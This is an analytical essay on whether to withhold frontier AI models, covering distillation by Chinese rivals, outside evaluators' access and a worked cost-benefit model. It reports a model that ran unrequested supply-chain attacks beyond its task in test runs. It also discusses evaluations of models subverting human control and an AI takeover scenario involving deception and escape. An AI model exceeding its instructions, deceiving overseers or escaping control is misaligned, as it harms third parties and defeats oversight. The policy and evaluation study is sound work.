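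It is still unclear whether the new defences will slow rivals. In November Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow from an estimated three to six months to as much as nine. At the time, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models across a range of benchmarks, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. But the United States had also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the developer Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method. For both reasons, the widening doesn't yet show how much the defences achieved.

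### How a delayed release affects the gap

ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that withholding American models may not help Chinese companies catch up, as critics often assume it will, because Chinese companies rely on those models. Suppose that copying and otherwise following American companies saves a Chinese developer six months. If the American companies hold each model for an extra six months, the Chinese developer loses about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may change little and could even widen. ChinaTalk distinguishes withholding from slowing development, since the American companies would keep improving their internal models.

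The argument depends on how much copying contributes. By IFP's figures, a Chinese developer is 6.5 months behind and would be 13 months behind without distillation. Assume, for simplicity, that American companies currently release models as soon as they finish them, and that they all then start delaying release by six months. If the developer stays 6.5 months behind the best public model, it will be 12.5 months behind the best internal one, almost as far as it would be without copying. Customers would see the same gap between American and Chinese models as before, but the real gap would have almost doubled.

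If distillation contributes nothing, the Chinese developer keeps its own pace and remains 6.5 months behind the best internal model. The models that Americans can buy are now six months old, so the Chinese developer is only about two weeks behind those. Its models, which may have open weights and weaker safeguards, would be nearly as good as anything on public sale. American companies would keep their internal lead but would have done very little to slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

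If copying saved rivals three or four months, the outcome would fall between these cases. The real gap would grow by roughly that much, and the public gap would shrink by the rest of the delay. Withholding thus slows rivals in proportion to how much they copy, but extending a delay beyond the time copying saves them gives no further protection against distillation.

The effect would also take time to appear, because rivals keep the outputs they have already collected and can go on learning from older public models. One company acting alone would achieve much less than the example suggests, because distillers can move to the best model still on sale, as MiniMax did within a day. If Anthropic withheld a model while OpenAI sold one of similar strength, a rival would lose only the chance to learn what was distinctive about Anthropic's.

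A company that withholds its strongest model can still give away some of that model's abilities by selling a smaller model trained on its answers, because a rival can distil the smaller model. The rival would gain less than by distilling the strongest model directly, particularly on long tasks that the smaller model can't complete.

### What withholding leaves exposed

Withholding a model keeps rivals from getting distillation material that no defence on a public product can remove, including its visible tool actions and the conversations that resellers collect. It does not prevent theft of the weights, which gives the thief the whole model rather than an imitation. A withheld model may be a more attractive target because nobody can buy access to it. A company that keeps its best models internal for longer therefore has more to lose from weak security.

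Methods also spread without access to a model. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that this spread is enough to offset a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that learned a competitor's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the competitor moved on. In practice, finding out what works takes longer. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so knowing what others have done evidently does not remove the need to experiment.

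Chinese developers can also distil each other's models. Once one of them has gained an American model's abilities through distillation and published its own model's weights, the others can freely distil that model, even if the American one has since been withdrawn. Withholding the next American model doesn't undo this, though it leaves them without a stronger model to distil.

A withheld model can still influence rivals if they know what it can do. According to a source quoted by AI Under Heaven, ChatGPT's success persuaded DeepSeek's founder that language models were a good bet, and the company might be working on self-driving cars today if ChatGPT had not appeared in 2022. If a developer announces that an unreleased model has proved a famous theorem, rivals get no outputs to train on, but they learn which abilities are within reach, and the news may persuade their investors to fund an attempt.

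## How much evidence limited access can recover

A company that wants to keep rivals from training on a model's answers can still let selected outsiders use the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did so through partner programmes, tests by government institutes, contracts with specialist evaluators and, from the autumn, evaluators who work inside the company. These arrangements differ in how many people get access, for how long, how much of the model those people see and whether they may publish what they learn. They also differ in how much of the model's output leaves the company's control, which affects how well they protect the model against copying.

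### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants use the model to find and fix flaws in software that many people depend on. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

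After one month, the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

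Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Ordinary users could hardly have measured the model's error rate this well, because a professional had to reproduce each flaw.

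The programme also showed that a company can learn about one effect on institutions, a backlog of repairs, without releasing the model. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to project maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many of the reports were recent and some repairs go unannounced, so the true repair rate was probably higher, but finding flaws had clearly become faster than fixing them.

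Almost all the evidence from Glasswing is about other people's software. Neither of Anthropic's two updates describes a partner who caught the model acting against instructions or found a way around its safeguards, and partners had little reason to look for either. Partners' detailed findings also stay private for months. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner, so Anthropic published only totals and a few examples.

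Partners used the model at large scale on their own code, so much more of its output left Anthropic's control than under the other arrangements. Google, one of the launch partners, also builds rival frontier models. Anthropic knows who each partner is, which makes secret copying riskier for a partner than for someone using a fraudulent account, but Anthropic still depends on the partners' honesty.

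### Government testing before release

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before the public can use them. They can test with safeguards switched off, which customers can't do. Only a small group of officials sees the output, so the extraction risk is low.

In April the British institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Such simulations, called cyber ranges, test reliability as well as skill. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step and no second attempts would finish all 32 about 19% of the time, while one with a 98% chance would finish about 52% of the time. By late May, according to Anthropic, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. This is good evidence of what the model can do, and it came while the public had no access. It is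 weaker evidence of what the model could do on real networks, where defenders may respond in ways the simulation's designers did not include.

The institute later tested whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its instructions, using a pre-release version in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported the results, which came out on 28 September. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or suppliers the victim trusts. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

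OpenAI's test, in which Sol often attacked the surrounding security infrastructure and Astra never did, had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results may be right because the tests used different traps, and neither describes the product that customers received. But anyone with only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra was much less likely to exceed its instructions. The institute corrected that impression with only limited access, although it published 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

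Governments need the companies' cooperation for this work. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives the US government up to 30 days with the most advanced models before release, but only if companies volunteer them. Kelly reported in September that the British institute was due to miss out on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that loses this access can still test the public version of a model, but it cannot test a model that the company never releases.

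### How long outside testers get

Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. According to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, testers often need that long for substantially new systems. Most published testing periods are much shorter. The table draws on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and Apollo Research's account of its time with GPT-6 Astra.

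| Model | Outside tester | Published testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
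| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Claude Opus 4.6 researched that compilation, and a person spot-checked it. The compilation leaves out models whose makers published no duration, so typical periods could be longer or shorter. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies in July about the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator, their answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks".

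Evaluators with only a few days mostly run existing tests, but unfamiliar failures call for new experiments. Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected such experiments to take too long. Evaluations are usually rushed to meet a launch date, which a withheld model does not have. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and had still not released it four months later, so it could have given evaluators several periods of 20 business days without delaying a launch.

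Contracts can also limit what testers publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, describes a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company defines confidential information broadly, the public may see only the findings the company is willing to release.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

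In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access close to that of employees. Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, but did not settle the rules on access and reporting. The investment gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

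The companies then negotiated over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, and that by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

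Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

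Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The second tier offers more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third and highest tier.

METR's reviews show what the extra access adds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024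 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work had probably caused most of the acceleration.

Customers could not have produced this estimate from the public models. Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, notes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails when the internal models are included. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the access changed their minds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

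Other researchers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broad conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust the ones METR chose.

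Six people also cannot read everything a frontier company writes. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up and to miss problems in areas it never reaches. He would still rather have the arrangement than not.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

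OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and that the nonprofit Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.

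Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms of limited access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff have access to several models, including at least one internal-only model, along with raw reasoning and many training transcripts. They accept no payment. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may say publicly if these affected its conclusions. But Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models, so the public and other developers will not learn of failures it finds in them. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings.

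Apollo faces a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours but makes it harder to publish a warning like the one two OpenAI employees gave before the Hugging Face attack.

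Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's promise. Critics cited in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak with others, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Before the programme began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

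Very little output can be copied when evaluators are embedded. At both companies they use the company's equipment on its premises, so what leaves is mainly a redacted report and whatever they remember.

### The evidence each arrangement recovers

The table compares the four arrangements on their current terms, for a frontier model that the public can't use. "Partly recovered" means that the arrangement produces some of the evidence that public use would, but in a form that is narrower, later or harder for outsiders to check.

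| Evidence | Partner programmes | Government testing | Contracted evaluators | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside flaw-finding | Partly recovered: partners may notice faults in the model, but few look for them | Partly recovered: experts can test without safeguards, but only briefly | Partly recovered: testers are skilled, but the company sets the time and scope | Partly recovered: evaluators see training and raw reasoning, but there are few of them |
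| Observed misuse | Lost: vetting keeps out likely misusers | Lost: tests measure what a criminal could do, not what criminals try | Lost: testers only imitate misusers | Lost: a withheld model has no hostile customers to observe |
| Effects on users and institutions | Partly recovered: partners see effects on their own professions | Lost: tests are short and involve no ordinary users | Lost: current contracts cover short tests, not long trials with volunteers | Partly recovered: evaluators can study effects on the company itself |
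| Independent research | Partly recovered: some partners can measure the model's abilities | Partly recovered: institutes choose their tests, but outsiders cannot repeat them | Partly recovered: the company can restrict questions and results | Partly recovered: evaluators have the best data, but others see a redacted account |
| Incident reports | Partly recovered: partners can report what happens on their own systems | Partly recovered: tests reveal simulated incidents only | Partly recovered: evaluators learn of real incidents only if the company asks them to investigate | Recovered at Anthropic, where METR may publish on incidents; partly recovered at OpenAI, which restricts results on internal-only models |

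Evidence of misuse is the hardest to replace. A security expert can imitate a criminal but would not have thought to run thousands of invented personas on dating apps. Developers can watch how people misuse weaker public models, or replay conversations from those models on the stronger, withheld one, but neither method shows what people would attempt with the stronger model.

Embedded evaluators can learn more about incidents than the public can. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack used raw reasoning that no customer could have seen, but the evaluators arrived after the harm. If evaluators had been working inside OpenAI in May, with access to its security alerts, they might have connected the warnings that different teams had failed to connect.

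The ratings for independent research could improve if companies let evaluators publish how often an internal-only model misbehaves without describing how the model works. A figure like the institute's 29.2% would give a rival very little to train on.

### Deep access for a few or ordinary access for many

*Beware delaying public deployment*, on a blog of AI Futures, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It appeared in June, while Mythos Preview was still closed to the public. It accepts that giving access to selected researchers, policymakers and businesses would bring some of the benefits of release, but guesses in a footnote that such access "misses out on most" of them.

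One reason to release models publicly is that wide use shows what they can do and makes society aware of it. In the AI 2027 scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, while the public uses models that are months behind, which contributes to a failure to act in time. The post also argues that release lets more defenders prepare, lets more researchers use and study the best models, and keeps a few organisations from holding all the most powerful AI. Limited access can provide some of these benefits, but only to the organisations a company chooses.

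Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear during internal use, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Ordinary customers, however many there are, can't observe training or monitoring.

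Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but events in 2026 support it. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a policy of releasing finished models would not have exposed it. METR's estimate of how fast AI research was accelerating also depended on information from inside the company.

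The AI Futures argument is more convincing about misuse, effects on society and independent checking of results, where the number and variety of users matter. Its claim that "most" of the benefit disappears is a guess, and is too broad if it includes evidence about dangerous abilities or a model's behavior in training. The public also learned from METR's report that AI progress had sped up, without getting access to the internal models, so awareness does not depend entirely on release.

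Partner programmes could recover more evidence by growing. The expanded Glasswing programme has about 200 organisations, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber abilities. In a programme that large, vetting would probably admit some people who misuse the model, as OpenAI's waitlist for GPT-3 did, and the company would begin to see in its logs how they do it. But far more of the model's output would also reach people the company barely knows, some of whom might sell it to a rival.

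## Weighing the evidence against the extraction risk

A company deciding whether to release a frontier model has to weigh the safety evidence from release against the harm from copying, which aren't measured in the same unit. Release produces jailbreak reports, usage logs and studies, while copying gives a rival months of progress. Rough formulas for each can't produce a trustworthy figure, but they show which assumptions decide the answer.

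### The terms on each side

The value of a release as evidence is the product of four quantities:

*evidence value = chance of a serious flaw the company has not found × added chance that public use finds it × chance that the finding changes a decision × harm avoided*

The added chance is the chance that somebody finds the flaw if the model is public, minus the chance that staff or selected outsiders find it if the company withholds the model. It is close to zero if good testers would have found the flaw anyway, however many reports the public sends in. Errors in the four quantities also multiply, so overestimating each by a factor of two gives a value 16 times too high.

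The extraction cost has two terms:

*extraction cost = months of catch-up a rival gains from this model's outputs × harm per month*

In weighing extraction risk, only the extra months by which withholding a model delays a rival should count, because a rival that can't query one model will query another. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an anonymous source who said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy.

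Misuse should be counted separately from extraction because the defences differ. Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop a criminal, and a classifier that blocks hacking requests does little against a rival collecting ordinary code from the model. The misuse estimate should include only harm that people could not have done without the model. On safety grounds alone, release is worthwhile if the value of the evidence exceeds the combined harm from extraction and misuse.

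### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and a unit is an arbitrary amount of harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw its company has missed. Public use raises the chance of finding the flaw by 50 percentage points, finding it has a 60% chance of changing a decision, and that change avoids 100 units of harm. The expected value of the evidence is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 9 units. If limited access would reveal 80% of the same flaws, public use adds 10 percentage points instead of 50, and the value falls to 1.8 units.

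Suppose also that the model's outputs save a rival two months and that each month saved does 10 units of harm. Extraction then does 20 units of harm, or 2 if defences remove 90% of it. The table excludes misuse.

| | Defences remove nothing (cost 20) | Defences remove 90% (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access finds none of the flaws (value 9) | Withhold, by 11 units | Release, by 7 units |
| Limited access finds 80% of the flaws (value 1.8) | Withhold, by 18.2 units | Nearly even: withhold, by 0.2 units |

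Release is better in only one of the four combinations, where limited access is a poor substitute and the defences work well. Even there, release is worse if misuse causes more than 7 units of harm. For release to break even, defences must remove at least 55% of the harm from extraction if limited access finds none of the flaws, and 91% if it finds 80% of them. With no defences, release would break even only if the finding avoided more than 222 units of harm instead of 100.

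Limited access recovers some kinds of evidence much better than others, but the 80% figure doesn't reflect this. Suppose half of the 9 units comes from flaws that skilled testers look for, and limited access recovers 80% of that half. The other half comes from misuse and effects on ordinary users, and limited access recovers only 10% of it. Public use then adds 0.9 + 4.05, or about 5 units, and release comes out about 3 units ahead when defences are strong. A company that relies on expert testers can therefore easily overestimate how much of the evidence from public use it has replaced.

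Greater capability also raises both the value of the evidence and the risk of release, so it doesn't by itself settle whether to release a model. A model far ahead of everything else on sale is more likely to have failures nobody has seen, but rivals could learn more from it and criminals could do more with it.

### Why a 90% cut in data may not be a 90% cut in copying

The most important number in the example is the 90%, but companies have so far measured how much text distillers extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that distillers get 90–99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the measure behind this claim as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Nobody has reported how much less a student model learns as a result.

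Additional data usually helps a student model less and less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival gains nothing from its first billion tokens and then gains the same amount from each tenfold increase. Cutting its data by 90%, from 100 billion tokens to 10 billion, would remove half the gain, and a 99% cut would remove all of it. In the worked example, halving the months the rival gains would leave 10 units of harm from extraction. That is just above the evidence value of 9, so the one combination that favoured release would now favour withholding.

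The real extraction campaigns were large enough for this to matter. By Nathan Lambert's lower estimate, MiniMax had collected about 120 billion tokens from Claude by February. A tenth of that is 12 billion, nearly twice what DeepSeek is thought to have used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1.

A rival that can collect only a tenth as much data will probably drop its least useful requests first. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems. A developer that wants only a few skills needs less data.

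Hidden reasoning can also be partly replaced. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. The reconstructed steps need not match the original model's, as long as they teach a method that works. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that, when computing power was limited, students given only summaries did better than students given the exact reasoning.

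Some evidence suggests that the defences slow rivals down. One of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were among the reasons Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot. Both sources were anonymous, and both companies also faced new limits on renting American chips abroad, which could explain the delays too.

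In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that defences against distillation would have the nearer-term effect, because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing power would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The November record fits this only partly, because Z.ai released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, on an existing base that month, and the late model was the flagship. GLM-5.4 may still have been weaker than it would have been with more copied data.

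Copying may also have contributed less than the companies claim, in which case even perfect defences would save few months. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* calls distillation an important problem but argues that distillation alone does not easily explain the narrow gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the best American models. The gap has since widened, which could mean that either copying or chips mattered more than it seemed.

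### How quickly flaws and copies appear

Copying starts almost as soon as a model is released. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It could do this because its accounts were already open. Resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace the ones that Anthropic bans, and one network had more than 20,000 running at the same time. Since rivals don't have to prepare for a new model, a company can't expect a period without copying after launch.

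Outsiders find some flaws just as quickly. CFG, a European think tank, notes in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release in 2022. 0DIN ran its whole catalogue of jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 on launch day, and users exposed the flattery of the GPT-4o update within about three days. Other evidence takes much longer to gather. Betley and colleagues published their findings on emergent misalignment the year after GPT-4o came out, and economists still disagree about AI's effect on employment nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

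A rival that extracts a model's outputs benefits only after it has collected them, trained on them and released its own model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Outside researchers can therefore get their quickest findings in the first weeks after a release, while rivals have only outputs to train on.

This suggests that the company could release the model for a short public trial and then withdraw it. Suppose outsiders find half of the quick flaws in the first week, while distillers collect outputs at a steady rate over 26 weeks. A one-week trial would then reveal half of those flaws while giving distillers about 4% of the data. That figure understates their gain, because they would collect faster if they knew the model was about to be withdrawn, and the first few per cent of the data are disproportionately useful for training. Fable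 5's three days on sale before the June suspension were something like an accidental trial, though the suspension also interrupted 0DIN's tests.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, summarises the economist Joshua Gans's argument that some harms, such as whether AI replaces workers, are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing AI down to avoid them makes little sense. He qualifies this by asking whether the deployment can be reversed. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, so it could still use what it had learned, but no company can take back outputs that a rival has already stored.

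A short delay before release postpones extraction but doesn't prevent it, so its main benefit is the time it gives the company to prepare. Contracted testers can look for flaws that are quick to find, since limited access substitutes best for public release on those. Software firms can repair what the model finds, and the company can improve its defences against copying. A few months can matter a great deal: OpenAI's protection of reasoning from earlier requests improved greatly between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. But OpenAI built those defences after a campaign against its public models, and a company with nothing on sale would have had less to learn from.

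The harm from a delay depends more on when the next model will be trained than on how long the delay lasts. Evidence can still change that model if it arrives before the company settles how to train it, but a month later it may only affect the generation after. A two-month delay could therefore do almost no harm at one company and considerable harm at another that starts training sooner.

### The case against delay unless internal use is delayed too

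*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that release helps rivals but still argues against holding models back, because of what happens inside the company during the wait. It describes the route to an AI takeover as a two-step loop. A company first uses an AI internally for research, including to develop a more capable successor, and then deploys the successor publicly. If the successor both wants to take over and can, it does. If not, the company uses it internally and the loop repeats.

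The catastrophe in this account happens after public release, but the post argues that safety checks at release come too late, because the system that did the research has already determined the successor's goals. In the AI 2027 scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December both the company and the government defer to that successor. The deaths don't occur until 2030, but a check on public release that year would come about two years too late for anyone to act on it.

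The post doubts that a company could keep to a policy of never releasing a system able to take over. Such a system might appear safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful. The system might also escape, or someone might steal its weights and deploy it. These arguments concern systems that do not yet exist, and they depend on the system already being misaligned. Evidence from present models bears on them only through signs such as the hidden reasoning that staff have described.

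The post names specific laws that could widen the internal–public gap. Several, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, add much more work before public release than before internal use, and legal liability for harm could have the same effect. These rules give companies a reason to keep a model internal for longer while using it just as much. The post also raises the concern that withholding concentrates power in a few organisations. The formula leaves this out because concentration of power is unrelated to what people learn about a model. For anyone who considers it a serious danger, it is a further reason against withholding.

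The post calls faster AI research by others "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Rivals could distil a public model or use it to automate their own research, which would shorten the time before very capable AI arrives and reduce the leading company's lead. Defences against distillation would not prevent rivals from automating research, and the post instead suggests safeguards that block frontier AI research. Anthropic had tried a covert limit of this kind on Fable 5 and dropped it within a day of release.

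The post guesses that the benefits of release outweigh the extraction risk, but estimates neither. It calls its recommendation tentative and says it is "far from confident" that policies delaying release do net harm. If copying recovers 6.5 months for rivals, as IFP estimates, the extraction risk would be large. If copying saves them only a month or two, the post's conclusion is much easier to accept.

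The post would have favoured releasing Claude Mythos soon after training, on the grounds that it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a high threshold for withholding a model. Maintainers were far behind in fixing the flaws Mythos had found, and an early release would have given attackers the same ability to find them. Someone who counts damage from ordinary crime as well as catastrophe could reasonably have waited.

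### The case for a wide gap

The post itself gives the best argument for delaying release. It says that for catastrophic misuse in the near and medium term, the best strategy might be to release models late enough never to advance the public frontier, so that defenders always have a better model than attackers. Project Glasswing works roughly on this principle. The approach needs years of discipline and would be costly, because the company would always sell a model weaker than its best. If the company later gave way and released a much stronger model, society would face a large jump in capability without having prepared for the steps in between.

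The post therefore rates delay as helpful against misuse in the near term, unclear in effect over roughly one to five years, and probably harmful after that. It argues that biological misuse is harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that refusals can prevent more of it without hindering defenders. This suggests treating the two fields separately. A company can release a model for general use but withhold its biology functions, which keeps much of the safety evidence and avoids much of the harm.

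Others want a wide gap to preserve a national lead. Anthropic has argued that limited computing power holds back China's developers, and that they have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use frontier AI for repression, hacking and military purposes. In the formula, this position corresponds to a high value for the harm from each month of catch-up.

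In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and that the lead should therefore be as large as possible. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. The answer matters because companies that lose some of their lead to copying may still have enough left for the slowdown they want. Suppose American companies want to slow down for three months. With a seven-month lead, they could lose two months to copying and still do so, but with a four-month lead, the same loss would limit the slowdown to two months.

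The size of the lead also depends on what American companies do with it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those built on domestic chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, bought training environments and espionage. They single out distillation because it is plausibly important and relatively easy to fix. If they are right, defences against copying are worth more to a company that plans to slow down than to one that doesn't.

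Hindustan Times raises the possibility that copying helps the leader. Some Chinese executives believe that relying on distillation will keep China permanently in second place, and researchers at Chinese companies suggest that AI systems able to build their own successors may need infrastructure that distillers will not have. On this view, a rival that copies gains months now but loses the ability to overtake the leader later, which would reduce the harm per month and could make it negative. The argument is speculative, and it does little to address the concern that copies lack safeguards, since a model in second place can still help a criminal.

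### Whether the withheld model builds its successor

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want neither release nor further training. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would succeed in deceiving them, and that many existing methods of control would then stop working. If so, such models would likely have serious flaws that nobody had seen, but public use would add little chance of finding them, because a model that can deceive its makers can probably deceive customers. Other staff would keep such models internal, but Business Today reports that researchers have warned that internal testing and use carry risks too.

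The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion on timing. He considers only the interests of existing people, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of the assumptions he models, the best course is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A brief pause at the end leaves little time for public evidence to accumulate, and AI Futures worries most about the internal work that comes before it.

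The table sets out what each position implies for release and for internal use.

| Position | Public release | Using the newest model to build its successor |
|---|---|---|
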